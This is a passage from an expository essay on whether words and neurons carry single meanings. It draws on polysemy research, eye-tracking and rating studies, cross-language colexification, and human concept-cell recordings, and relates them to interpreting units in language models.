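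The lists of senses would have to be very long. One linguist identified nearly a hundred uses of "over", and an editor revising the *Oxford English Dictionary* compiled 645 meanings of "run". Choosing from them would also be laborious, because the right sense of one word often depends on the senses of the others. A sentence containing five words with four senses each has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations of senses. Separate lists also leave out patterns shared across words. "Chicken", "rabbit" and "turkey" can each refer to an animal or to its meat, and a diner who has never seen "ostrich" on a menu will understand it at once. Linguists call this regular polysemy.

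On a different account, people store one core meaning and context supplies the rest, as in Ruhl's treatment of "open". This account works best for verbs. Falkum and Vicente describe Alexandra Spalek's analysis of the Spanish verbs *cortar* ("cut") and *romper* ("break"), which apply to communications and laws as well as physical objects. She suggests that both verbs mean that something connected comes apart, and that *cortar* adds that the separation is controlled. Her analysis is specific enough to predict new uses, unlike "keep always means keep".

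Cores are harder to find for nouns. One proposed core for "rabbit" includes being animate, a farm animal, edible and meat. Foraker and Murphy objected that a running rabbit is not meat and a stewed one is not animate. Falkum and Vicente answer that a core could be a cluster of features, most of which are present in most uses. But such a core is much like one of Wittgenstein's family resemblances, and Ruhl wanted a general meaning present in every use.

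A third possibility is one entry that holds several linked senses. In James Pustejovsky's theory of the "generative lexicon", the entry for a noun records what kind of thing it names, what the thing consists of, what it is for and how it comes about. The entry for "school" would cover an institution that educates people, along with its building, teachers and pupils, and in a sentence about a leaking roof the word would mean the building. The version of atomism that treats concepts as pointers to stored information is similar, except that the senses are outside the symbol that points to them. Falkum and Vicente suggest that people may store nouns this way and verbs as something closer to a core meaning. We bake a potato by heating it and a cake by making it, and most of that difference could come from what we know about potatoes and cakes.

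Some senses may not be stored in memory. Falkum describes a hunter who says he prefers using "rabbit" at this time of year, meaning an electronic device that imitates rabbit calls. Listeners are unlikely to have stored that sense or a rule that produces it, so they must work it out. Falkum accepts that frequent extensions, such as using an animal's name for its meat, may become routine, and that people may store some of them. Devitt (2021), in *Semantic Polysemy and Psycholinguistics*, argues instead that polysemy typically comes from what words mean in the language, with inference playing a smaller part.

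The fairness argument is affected by which of these accounts is right. If people store a list of senses, each entry has one sense and would pass the single-meaning test, even though the word itself fails it. A core meaning would also pass, if someone could state it. Only the cluster account clearly supports the critics, because under it a single stored item covers both a building and its staff and works well in a human mind.

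### What readers do when a word changes sense

In 1990, Frazier and Rayner tested whether readers choose a sense as soon as they reach an ambiguous word. They tracked readers' eye movements on sentences in which the deciding words came last, such as "Of course the pitcher pleased Mary, throwing so many curve balls." A reader who had taken the pitcher for a jug would have to go back. Other sentences used polysemous words. In one, a newspaper was destroyed, and the reader learned only afterwards whether it was a printed copy left in the rain or a company that had managed its advertising badly. Haber and Poesio report that late information slowed people down only when the word was a homonym, like "pitcher". Sentences with polysemous words took about as long to read as unambiguous ones.

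Frazier and Rayner concluded that a reader of "newspaper" begins with whatever its senses share and adds detail when necessary. But the senses were not completely merged, because people read more slowly when earlier words in the sentence required the less preferred sense. Readers therefore seem to settle on one sense of "newspaper" once they have a reason to.

Klein and Murphy reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001, using short phrases. In one experiment, people memorized phrases like "shredded paper", then saw test phrases and had to say whether they had seen the word "paper" before. They had seen it in every case, and they answered correctly 79% of the time when the whole phrase was the same, 64% when the phrase was new but used the same sense, and 56% when it used a different sense. Changing the phrase lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points even when the sense stayed the same,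 and changing the sense lowered it by another 8.

In another experiment, people judged as quickly as they could whether a phrase made sense. After "daily paper", they found "liberal paper" easier to judge than "shredded paper". Accuracy was 96% when the previous phrase had used the same sense of the word and 87% when it had used a different one. The difference in speed was less reliable. When Klein and Murphy repeated the experiment with homonyms, they found that a change of meaning did not impair performance significantly more or less than it had for polysemous words. They concluded that people store the senses of polysemous words separately. However, failing to detect a difference between two effects is weaker evidence that they match than measuring both precisely and getting similar results.

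Klein (2000), in *Paper Has Been My Ruin*, went on to examine how people might organize separately stored senses. In experiments she and Murphy published in 2002, people matched phrases such as "wrapping paper" with either another sense of the same word ("liberal paper") or a different word for something of a similar kind ("smooth cloth"). They chose the other sense of the same word only 20% of the time, so people do not think newspapers are much like wrapping paper. But someone with a single entry for "paper" could think the same, since wrapping paper has more in common with cloth than with a newspaper that supports the liberals.

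Related senses can also speed up word recognition. In a lexical decision task, people see or hear something and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity* (Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, 2000) cites several reports that people recognize words with many meanings, such as "ring", faster than words with few, such as "hotel". Those reports did not clearly separate related senses from unrelated meanings. *Making Sense of Semantic Ambiguity* (Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, 2002) did, and found in three experiments that several unrelated meanings slowed recognition, while many related senses sped it up. Falkum and Vicente point out that the list account has trouble explaining this. If people search the whole list, extra senses should slow them down, and if they go straight to the right sense, extra senses should make no difference.

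One explanation of the slowing, described by Maciejewski and Klepousniotou (2020), is that a word like "bank" partly activates both of its meanings, which then compete until one wins. Other researchers think the delay arises later, when people choose a response. If they are right, slow responses to homonyms are weaker evidence about how meanings are stored.

The competition explanation comes from models in which a word's meaning is a pattern of activity spread across a network, and understanding the word means settling into a stable pattern. The patterns for two unrelated meanings are far apart and compete. The patterns for related senses could lie close together in one broad region that the network can enter easily. In such a model, it is hard to say whether "paper" has one stored meaning or several, because its senses are different stable patterns within a single region.

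Klepousniotou, Titone and Romero (2008), in *Making sense of word senses*, reused Klein and Murphy's method because the existing studies contradicted one another. Some of Klein and Murphy's supposedly polysemous words had turned out to be homonyms. Klepousniotou and colleagues used new words, sorted by how much their senses overlap. Overlap was high for metonymy, where a word also names something closely connected with its usual referent, as "chicken" names both the bird and its meat. It was lower for metaphors, such as the mouth of a river, and lowest for homonyms.

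The effect of an earlier phrase depended on how much a word's meanings overlapped. When a phrase used a word's more common meaning, a helpful earlier phrase sped people up for homonyms and metaphors but not for metonymic words. For less common meanings of words with low overlap, accuracy was 97% after a phrase that used the same meaning, 88% after a neutral one and 79% after a conflicting one. So switching between unrelated meanings makes readers much less accurate, but the results for "paper" do not apply to words like "chicken".

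In 2012, Klepousniotou and other colleagues found further evidence by measuring the N400, an electrical brain response that is weaker when a word is easier to process in its context. After a homonym such as "panel", the response was weaker mainly for words related to its dominant meaning. After a polysemous word, whether metaphorical like "lip" or metonymic like "rabbit", it was weaker for words related to either sense.

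### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from which words researchers test. The senses of "paper" are far apart for a polysemous word, while those of "chicken" are close together. Foraker and Murphy, who support the list account, acknowledge that how people activate senses may depend on the word and the type of polysemy. Jager, Green and Cleland report in *Polysemy in the Mental Lexicon* that several researchers have suggested ambiguity is a continuum, from words with a few entries that do not overlap to words with many that overlap strongly.

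The tasks also differ in whether they require a particular sense. A person can recognize "paper" as an English word without settling on one, and plenty of related information may make the word more familiar. To decide whether "shredded paper" is meaningful, the person has to think of the material. A single rich entry could help with the first task and slow the second, because the reader would have to turn from one part of the entry to another. A delay in switching senses therefore doesn't prove that they are stored separately. The lack of a delay doesn't prove there is a single entry either, since two strongly linked entries might activate each other.

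The timing of the context may matter most. Klein and Murphy's adjectives came before the noun, so people knew which sense of "paper" was meant by the time they read it. In Frazier and Rayner's newspaper sentences, people had no reason to choose a sense until later. Steven Frisson got both results with one kind of noun, words like "book" and "journal", which have a concrete sense and a more common abstract one.

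When Frisson gave people pairs of phrases, they took longer to accept "scary book" after "bound book" than after "well-plotted book", as Klein and Murphy would expect. When he tracked people's eyes as they read sentences with no earlier clue to the sense of "book", they had no more trouble with "Mary told me that the book was bound" than with "Mary told me that the book was scary". If they had chosen the more common sense on reading "book", the "bound" sentence should have been harder. They did slow down in sentences such as "Mary told me that the bound book was scary", and switching from the concrete sense to the abstract one slowed them more than the reverse. Frisson thinks that readers start with a general representation that covers the established senses and then settle on one. His reading results fit this account but don't show whether the general representation is a thin core or a cluster.

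Even within metonymy, some changes of sense are harder than others. Petra Schumacher recorded the brain activity of German speakers as they read sentences such as "He quickly drank the cup", where the container stands for what is in it. These produced a stronger late response than ordinary sentences about cups. Sentences about fastening a magic potion to a belt, where the drink stands for its container, did not produce a stronger response than ordinary sentences about the potion. Schumacher suggests that because a cup may be empty but a liquid always has to be in something, mentioning a drink makes a container available without extra effort.

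*Connecting the research fields of lexical ambiguity and figures of speech* controls for the number of senses and reports an advantage for metaphorical words and a disadvantage for metonymic ones, the reverse of some earlier results. It concludes that people do not inherently store the two kinds differently.

Haber and Poesio favour hybrid accounts, which combine a single entry with some structure inside it. In one of these, by Marina Ortega-Andrés and Agustin Vicente, the senses in an entry form groups. Readers should switch easily between senses in the same group but slow down when switching between groups. This account fits the mixed results, perhaps too well, because a theorist could group together whichever senses readers had found easy to switch between. Testing it requires specifying the groups before running the experiment.

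The defenders' distinction between related and unrelated contents therefore has psychological support, but not for every polysemous word. The senses of "chicken" seem to behave differently from the meanings of "bank", but the senses of "paper" sometimes behave much like those of "bank". These are the senses that made a unit for newspaper companies and newsprint hard to classify.

### A heavy book that is well written

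Readers seem to understand "The book is heavy but well written" without choosing one sense of "book", even though only a physical copy can be heavy and only a text can be well written. Linguists use the term copredication for cases like this, in which two predicates that need different senses apply to the same noun. Liu describes how philosophers have discussed it at length for nouns such as "book" and "London". A pronoun can also have a different sense from the noun it refers back to. In Falkum and Vicente's example, "That book is boring. Put it on the top shelf", "it" refers to the copy, although the first sentence is about the contents.

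Copredication is a problem for anyone who lists a word's senses separately. If the list has a copy sense and a text sense, choosing either leaves half of the sentence without a suitable subject. We could add a combined sense, a copy together with its text, but other words would need many more combinations. Ortega-Andrés and Vicente point out that we can describe Brazil in one sentence as large, Portuguese-speaking, a republic and a winner of the World Cup, which apply respectively to a territory, a population, a state and a football team. Four senses give 11 combinations of two or more, and it is hard to believe that people store all of them.

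The cluster account handles the problem better. Pustejovsky treats "book" as naming a special type of thing with a physical part and an informational part, so "heavy" applies to one and "well written" to the other. On this view, "book" in the example has one complex meaning.

But the way people count books suggests that copies and texts are separate concepts. A shelf with two copies of *Middlemarch* and one of *Emma* holds three books for someone packing it, but two for someone planning to read everything on it. A single concept covering both copies and texts would need two ways of counting. *Explaining systematic polysemy* argues that such differences in what concepts count as one thing explain why regular polysemy follows some patterns and not others. If so, people distinguish the copy from the text even though they can use one word for both in the same sentence.

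Some theorists use copredication to separate the kind of polysemy found in "book" from accidental ambiguity. This is a new use of the zeugma test, and the result still depends on how a sentence is worded. The linguist Elliot Murphy found that people accepted sentences more readily when a concrete sense came before an abstract one.

People's ratings of these sentences also vary by degree. Haber collected close to 18,000 judgements of similarity and acceptability from volunteers, using sentences such as one about a newspaper that fired its editor and got wet in the rain. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptability averaged 0.83 when both halves of the sentence used the same sense of a word, 0.64 when they used different senses of a polysemous word, and 0.41 when they used unrelated meanings. The intermediate rating of 0.64 does not clearly show whether a polysemous word has one sense or two.

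It is also unclear how often people combine senses this way. Ježek and Vieu searched Italian text for phrases in which a verb and an adjective require different senses of the same noun, as in "he picked up the interesting book". The best candidates, the words for letter, newspaper and document, were used this way in only about 2% of the matches. The search found an estimated 6% of the relevant cases and returned many false ones, so the true rate is uncertain. If it is very low, phrases like "heavy but well written" may be clever uses of language and a poor guide to how people normally store word meanings.

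### Whether people agree on the number of senses

Sources differ on how many senses "book" has, though each count has a use and none is obviously a mistake. WordNet, a large database that computational linguists have used as a standard list of senses, gives the noun seven. CoreLex, a database derived from WordNet, reduces these to two basic types, artifact and communication, and then joins them in one combined type. *A unified account of polysemy within LCCM Theory* (Evans, 2015) distinguishes four readings, because a book can be heavy as an object, illegible as a text, boring to read, or long in the time it takes.

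WordNet draws very fine distinctions between senses and does not record which senses are related. For "bass", it lists the lowest part of the musical range separately from the lowest part in polyphonic music, and does not mark these two senses as any closer to each other than to the fish. When people label the words in a text with WordNet senses, they agree only 67% to 78% of the time. Haber and Poesio note that even expert annotators disagree.

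Agreement often reaches 90% or more when researchers merge related senses into broader groups, as they have done especially for verbs. This suggests many disagreements are about closely related senses. But the higher agreement does not show that the broader groups are the true ones, because people also agree more often by chance when they have fewer options. Two people guessing at random would agree half the time on a word with two senses and an eighth of the time on a word with eight.

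In 1997, the lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff doubted that there was a principled way to decide when two senses differ enough to deserve separate entries, or to represent what they have in common. Haber and Poesio associate him and many cognitive linguists with the view that words have no fixed meanings, and that each use of a word is a cue for constructing one. If that view is right, people have no stored senses to count.

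The Word-in-Context dataset contains over 7,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. Annotators don't have to choose from a list of definitions. Minegishi and colleagues adapted this format to test SAEs. But the task still requires a yes or no answer for cases like the two uses of "newspaper", where neither answer may seem right.

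Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord argued in 2013 for studying word meaning without assuming hard boundaries between uses. Several research groups have done this by asking people for graded judgements. Trott and Bergen (2021) tested 38 homonyms and 74 polysemous words. They had 77 people rate, on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, how related a word's uses were in pairs of short sentences, such as "He saw a fruit bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". The median rating was 4 for the same sense, 0 for unrelated meanings and 2 for different senses of a polysemous word, where ratings also varied much more.

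Haber's ratings of similarity had the same order but different spacing:

| Pair of uses | Trott and Bergen, median (0 to 4) | Haber, mean (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 4 | 0.89 |
| Different senses of a polysemous word | 2 | 0.73 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0 | 0.17 |

Related senses are halfway up Trott and Bergen's scale but close to the top of Haber's. Haber and Poesio think word order may explain this. Trott and Bergen usually put the clue before the ambiguous word, as in "fruit bat", so readers could choose a sense immediately. Haber put it afterwards, which let readers leave the sense open. Klein and Murphy's experiments also differed from Frazier and Rayner's in when the clue came. If word order is the explanation, this timing affects considered judgements as well as reading.

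Both sets of ratings suggest that word meaning has categories as well as degrees. Same-sense pairs gather near one end of the scale and unrelated pairs near the other, as we would expect if people distinguish fairly sharply between the two kinds of bank. Polysemous pairs spread across the range between them. But an average can hide how this spread arises. An average score of 0.5 might mean that every rater finds two uses moderately similar, or that half find them identical and half find them unrelated.

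These figures provide a baseline for judging units. If people reading a unit's top examples disagree in a quarter of cases about whether it has one meaning or two, they agree about as often as people who label ordinary words using a dictionary, so their disagreement is not good evidence that the unit is defective. But people agree much more about homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, so the disagreement over "book" is no excuse for a unit that responds to both cats and cars.

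### Words that cover both the sun and the moon

Translation offers evidence about related meanings that does not depend on speakers' ratings. If many unrelated languages use one word for the same two things, the overlap is unlikely to be an accident. Haber and Poesio cite a study by Srinivasan and Rabagliati that found 27 patterns of English polysemy in 14 other languages. In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015) searched for such links more systematically in 81 languages, chosen to represent different language families and parts of the world.

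They began with 22 basic meanings about the sky and the landscape, such as SUN, STONE and WATER. They looked up every word for each meaning in each language, then translated those words back to find their other meanings. The Lakhota word *wi*, for example, means sun, moon and month, so it adds a link between SUN and MOON. Japanese instead links SUN with divinity and time. They added up the links across all the languages to produce a network in which the strongest connections join meanings that often share a word.

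The network has three clusters with few connections between them. One contains meanings related to water, another joins stone with mountains, and the third includes the sky, wind, fire, earth and periods of time such as days and years. To see whether the pattern depended on culture or surroundings, Youn and colleagues divided the languages by geography, climate and whether their speakers had a literary tradition. They built a tree for each group, with closely linked meanings on neighbouring branches. The trees were more alike than trees with randomly shuffled meanings, and in every group SEA and SALT were closer to each other than to SUN.

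The trees resemble each other, but far from exactly. Youn and colleagues compared them by checking which two meanings were closest in every set of three. The trees for the Americas and Oceania gave different answers for 56% of these sets, whereas shuffled trees would differ on about 67% on average. Random variation between small samples of languages could account for the differences, so they found no significant effect of environment or culture. With so much variation, though, they could have missed a modest one.

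Some meanings share words much more than others. EARTH has hundreds of links and SALT only a few. Youn and colleagues asked whether this came from a handful of unusual languages or from the meanings themselves. They predicted the number of links for a meaning *S* in a language *L* from two totals:

$$n_{SL} \approx n_S \times \frac{n_L}{N}$$

Here $n_S$ is the number of links for that meaning across all the languages, $n_L$ is the number for all meanings in that language, and $N$ is the overall total. If EARTH accounted for a tenth of all links, a language with 50 links should have about five for EARTH. The formula fitted well except for SUN, MOON and ASHES. So how widely a meaning shares its words seems to depend mostly on the meaning, and on the language only through its total number of links.

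This partly supports the unrelatedness reply. People all over the world find certain meanings close enough to share a word, so relatedness is more than the opinion of whoever is inspecting a unit. Languages divide things up differently, as the example of the two kinds of gate shows, but the meanings they combine are not a random selection.

The researchers chose the 22 meanings in advance from a standard list of basic vocabulary and identified them with English words, so their network cannot show whether these or some other concepts are the primitive ones from which people might build all the others. They relied on dictionaries written in modern European languages, whose words are themselves polysemous. English "day", for instance, can mean either daylight hours or 24 hours, and the study depended on lexicographers to mark the difference. Words for sky and landscape may also behave differently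 from words for emotions, tools or laws.

A shared word does not imply a shared concept either. Lakhota speakers use one word for the sun and the moon but can tell them apart. Youn and colleagues suggest that many of the links come from words whose use is spreading from one meaning to a similar one. A word's history can leave such a link, so the link need not show how any living speaker stores the word. The links also don't show which meanings are parts of others. SUN and MOON might both contain a simpler idea, such as a light in the sky, or they might have no parts and merely remind people of each other. On Youn and colleagues' interpretation, SALT has few links because few meanings are similar to it, so its lack of links is not evidence that it is a primitive.

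## Whether neurons in the human brain have single meanings

Recording from single neurons is closer to how researchers inspect a neural network than measuring reading times or ratings, which show how people handle words but not what individual neurons do. Much of the evidence comes from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is essential for memory and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Some researchers find neurons there that each respond to a particular person or place, while others find neurons that respond to many unrelated words.

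### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Some of these patients can have surgery to remove the tissue where the seizures start. To find it, surgeons may first have to implant electrodes, which stay in place for a few days to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains how researchers use this time to record the activity of individual neurons. Fine wires at the tip of each electrode pick up the electrical spikes of nearby neurons. One wire usually picks up several neurons, so a computer sorts the spikes by shape to work out which neuron produced each one.

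The patient then looks at about 100 pictures, each shown six times for one second. Researchers choose pictures that the patient is likely to care about, such as relatives, celebrities and landmarks. When a picture makes a neuron fire, they later show the patient other pictures of the same person or thing. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues used this procedure in the first study of what neuroscientists now call concept cells. The best-known of these cells responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other people, animals and places.

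The pictures of Aniston differed in pose, clothes and background, so a shared visual detail is an unlikely explanation. Such neurons also responded to a person's written name, and a later study found responses to the name spoken by a computer. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron that responded to Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. Researchers could tell from the activity of such neurons which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture. When they showed pictures so briefly that patients sometimes missed them, the neurons fired only if the patient recognized the person. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, add that neurons selective for an individual also respond to a pronoun that refers to them. Since "she" can refer to any woman, these neurons cannot be responding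 to a word form.

A defender of the single-meaning standard could cite these recordings against the claim that minds have no single-meaning parts, but the clearest examples are neurons for individuals, such as Aniston, Stonehenge or the musician George Harrison. "Game" and "paper" are difficult because each covers many different things, a problem that the concept of one particular woman hardly raises. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also say that concept cells do not encode categories, such as the fact that Aniston is an actress. A brain could therefore have clear single-meaning cells for individuals without having comparable cells for games.

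### How many things a concept cell responds to

For *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 signals from 17 patients, 756 from single neurons and 659 from small groups of neurons that the sorting could not separate. They showed the patients up to 12 pictures per session, chosen because an earlier screening suggested that some neuron responded to them. Of the signals, 339 responded to at least one picture. The researchers removed 25 that responded to more than one and called the other 314 selective. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name of what was in the picture, and the researchers counted only these as concept cells.

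All 86 responded to exactly one picture because the definition required it. A more informative figure is that only 25 of the 339, about 7%, responded to more than one. But a dozen pictures are a small sample of what a person knows. Suppose a neuron responds to a fraction $p$ of all the things a person can recognize, and researchers show $n$ of them at random. Among neurons that respond to anything, the share that respond to exactly one picture is

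$$\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

If $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 12, the share is about 95%. In someone who can recognize 10,000 people, places and things, each neuron would then respond to 100 of them, yet nearly all the neurons that responded in the experiment would seem to have a single meaning. If the experiment used 100 pictures instead of 12, the share would fall to 58%.

In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) showed all 25 patients the same 100 pictures, which came from ten categories, such as birds and furniture. Of 4,917 signals, 785 responded to at least one picture. Among these, 57% of those in the hippocampus responded to only one picture, as did 43% of those in the amygdala. When a neuron responded to several pictures, they often came from the same category. The match between the hippocampal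 57% and the calculated 58% may be a coincidence, because real neurons differ in selectivity and the pictures were not a random sample. Still, the calculation shows that a neuron that responds to only one picture in a test can respond to a hundred things outside it.

Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that each neuron in the region helps represent between 50 and 150 individuals or objects. They treat it as an upper limit, partly because researchers choose pictures that are likely to get a response, and partly because a half-hour session probably won't include any of the things that a very selective neuron responds to.

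Searching for strong responses also favours selective cells. Reber and colleagues warn that strict criteria may have led earlier researchers to overestimate how many neurons respond in an all-or-none way. In their data, the neurons that failed the criterion still carried information, since their combined activity was more alike for two birds than for a bird and a chair. Ignoring such weak activity is like judging a network unit only by its strongest activations, which made units look more consistent than they were.

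Errors in sorting spikes have the opposite effect. Neighbouring neurons usually respond to unrelated things, so two neurons that a computer fails to separate can look like one polysemantic neuron. Rey and colleagues describe a wire that picked up 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. A neuron responding to Vladimir Putin produced 4% of them, and another responding to the Taj Mahal produced 1%. If the computer had merged these two, an observer might have reported a single neuron that responded to both.

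### Aeroplanes and Leslie Nielsen

Even well-separated concept cells sometimes respond to more than one thing. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a hippocampal neuron that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the 1980 film *Airplane!* The label "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is imperfect too, because that neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, another star of the television series *Friends*, though not to the rest of the cast. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it did not respond to pictures of Aniston with her former husband Brad Pitt.

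A neuron's responses might still share a single meaning under a broader description. If the aeroplane neuron represents the film, for example, it should also respond to other actors and scenes from it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga apply a test of this kind to a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both appeared in *Rocky* films. It did not respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky, so they conclude that it did not represent the category of *Rocky* characters. But "Rocky's opponents" would include Mr. T and Lundgren and exclude Stallone. To test that description, researchers would have to show the patient Apollo Creed, whom Rocky fought in the first two films. *A theory of the brain* mentions a neuron that responded to a spider and a snake but to no other animals, and "frightening animals" is an equally tempting label for it. Such labels are easy to invent afterwards, like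 the theme of pleasure that supposedly united recipes and erotica in a GPT-2 neuron.

Polysemy is a poor description of the Leslie Nielsen neuron. The connection between Nielsen and an aeroplane resembles metonymy, because it depends on association rather than similarity. But all English speakers share the link between a chicken and its meat, and it follows a pattern that extends to other animals. Nobody uses Nielsen's name to refer to an aeroplane, and a patient who had never seen the film would have no reason to connect them.

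Arruda and Quian Quiroga think these neurons reflect associations from the patient's own experience. On their account, a group of neurons represents each person or thing, and the groups for associated things share some neurons. They cite an experiment in which patients learned to pair pictures of unrelated things. Neurons that had responded to one picture in a pair began to respond to the other. In about half the cases, the new response was not measurably slower than the old one. This suggests that the neuron had come to respond directly to the second picture, because the response should have taken longer if that picture had only reminded the patient of the first.

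In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) asked patients to compare two pictures shown one after the other, for instance by deciding which object was bigger. One neuron responded to a tie. It also fired when a strawberry followed the tie, but only if the patient had to compare the two, not if the patient had to count coloured crosses instead. Of the 61 concept cells in the study, 33 showed responses of this kind, with a delay about 400 milliseconds longer than for their preferred picture. The patient was presumably still thinking about the tie, so it would be a mistake to add "strawberry" to the neuron's meanings. Comparing how quickly the Leslie Nielsen neuron responds to him and to aeroplanes could help to show whether he triggers it directly or only by reminding the patient of aeroplanes.

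Other researchers have suggested that some apparent associations arise because neurons respond to faces that look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this suggestion showed each picture only once and used a weak criterion for a response. Visual similarity could conceivably explain a neuron that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow, but it is hard to see how it would explain one that responds to both Nielsen and aeroplanes.

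If the neuron has two triggers, Barez and colleagues' definition makes it a candidate for polysemanticity, since an actor and an aeroplane are distinct concepts. Under Olah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether a film is enough to make them related. Someone who had never heard of *Airplane!* would probably find the combination as arbitrary as cats and cars. The relation is in the patient's memory, so an observer cannot find it by studying the pictures.

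### Neurons that respond to unrelated words

*A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus* (Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of much more thorough mixing in hundreds of hippocampal neurons, recorded while patients listened to stories. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, and the researchers found word meaning in the joint activity of many neurons. They compared this activity with embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Words with similar embeddings tended to produce similar activity, but only when the embeddings took account of the surrounding sentence. With embeddings that give a word the same numbers in every sentence, the relationship was reversed. The range of neural responses to a word also varied with how polysemous it was, as we would expect if the neurons respond to a word's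 meaning in context.

The same laboratory made a stronger claim in a preprint of May 2026, which Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, summarize. Fifteen patients listened to 47 minutes of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a total of 7,346 words, while the team recorded 498 neurons in the hippocampus. Using only the nouns, the researchers modelled each neuron's firing from GPT-2's embeddings, reduced to 100 numbers per word. The model calculates a score for each word $w$:

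$$s(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} \beta_k\, e_k(w)$$

Here $e_k(w)$ is the *k*-th number for the word $w$, and $\beta_k$ is a weight fitted to that neuron. A higher score means more predicted firing. The team used these weights to predict how a neuron would respond to 50,000 nouns, and the predictions for individual neurons had several separate peaks.

The team also split the whole population's activity into 13 components, called modules, and looked at the words that scored highest on each. These words were closer in meaning than randomly chosen words in one module, no closer or further apart than chance in eight, and significantly further apart in four. In a separate test on single neurons, a neuron's preferred nouns were also further apart in meaning than random nouns, whether the researchers took its top 10 or its top 100. Yan and Hayden conclude that the neurons are polysemantic, and that the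 brain uses superposition to represent more things than it has neurons.

A module is a weighting of the entire population, so a module with unrelated words does not establish that any one neuron responds to all of them. The team's distance measure may also be a problem. They scored the modules with fastText, whose embeddings ignore context. Franch and colleagues had found that, for embeddings of that type, words with similar meanings produced less similar activity. If that also holds here, words that produce similar activity should be far apart in fastText, and some modules should look dispersed for that reason alone. The test on single neurons avoids this problem because it used contextual embeddings from GPT-2.

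### What the word models can and cannot show

Most of the responses behind the peaks are predictions. Patients heard 7,346 words, so they can't have heard at least 85% of the 50,000 nouns. The predictions may be good, since the team could identify many of the words patients heard from the recorded activity. But playing a patient two unrelated words, such as "otter" and "mortgage", would test more directly whether a neuron responds to both.

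The peaks also depend on the map. In the 100-dimensional space, the score above rises steadily in one direction, so it has no separate peaks. Words far along that direction may differ in every other respect, and they form separate groups when the space is drawn on a flat page. The team drew the map with t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but can split a group or distort the gaps between groups. They found the clusters on this map, then measured the distances between them in the original space. The distances are therefore free of the map's distortion, but the choice of which words form a cluster is not. They report that the clusters are more evenly spaced than chance would produce. Some even spacing is expected when a program looks for groups with gaps between them, so the comparison with chance is informative only if the random data went through the same steps.

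A neuron can respond to words that are far apart in an embedding and still have a single meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to how dangerous something is might have "shark", "cliff" and "landmine" among its top nouns, which are far apart in most embeddings. Yan and Hayden say their categories can include abstract themes, such as everything to do with Christmas. Embeddings can capture such themes because they learn from which things people often mention together. They are worse at capturing a property that cuts across topics, and they can't capture a private association. GPT-2 may place Leslie Nielsen and an aeroplane far apart, so a patient's personal link between them would count as evidence of unrelated meanings. Some of the mixing that Yan and Hayden report could be the same kind of association that Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe, though this is unlikely to explain neurons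 that respond to a great many words.

Yan and Hayden checked whether their model favours broad responses. They repeated the analysis with a method that sets most weights to zero, and the results held. They also compared the real neurons with simulated concept cells, each of which responded to between 0.2% and 1% of items. The real neurons spread their firing much more evenly, averaging 0.91 on a scale where 0 means responding to one word and 1 means responding equally to all of them. The real neurons also carried more information about each word than the simulated cells did, so their broad responses were not just noise.

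This comparison rules out a hippocampus made up of such simulated cells, but few researchers think the hippocampus is like that. Rey and colleagues report that inhibitory neurons respond to more pictures than other neurons do, so any unselected sample will include some neurons that respond broadly. Real concept cells also respond to things associated with their concept, which could give a population of them some of the structure that the simulated cells lacked. A neuron for Stonehenge would contribute only background firing to recordings made during stories that never mention it.

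The speed of the speech is another difficulty. The stories ran at about 2.6 words per second, or one every 0.38 seconds, and neurons in this region respond about 0.3 seconds after a picture appears. If they take about as long to respond to speech, much of the response to one word will arrive during the next, and researchers need a model to estimate which word caused which spikes. Picture screening avoids this problem because there is a pause after each picture.

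The preprint appeared before peer review. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* reports that a separate study of bilingual patients by the same laboratory has passed peer review. In a release from Baylor College of Medicine, Yan says this study found that populations of neurons represent meaning in bilingual people, and that the brain does not seem to rely on cells that translate one word at a time. This agrees with the preprint's general picture but does not test the claim that single neurons respond to unrelated words.

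### Whether context changes what a neuron responds to

Yan and Hayden report that neurons in all 15 patients changed their preferences from one story to another. About a quarter of the neurons seemed to respond to words only when the researchers used a model in which earlier words could change a neuron's preferences. If that is right, it complicates their main result. A neuron that responded to just one kind of thing in each story, but a different kind in each of the six, would seem to respond to six kinds once the researchers combined the stories. It would be polysemantic over the whole session, but someone who knew which story was playing could give it one label for that story.

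In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), patients learned two stories about the same person or place. Which story it was made no difference to 97% of the neurons that responded to that person or place, and to 100% during recall. The researchers could tell from all the neurons together who or what a story was about, but not which story it was. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this as support for the view that concept cells keep their meaning and that memories of events come from several cells firing together.

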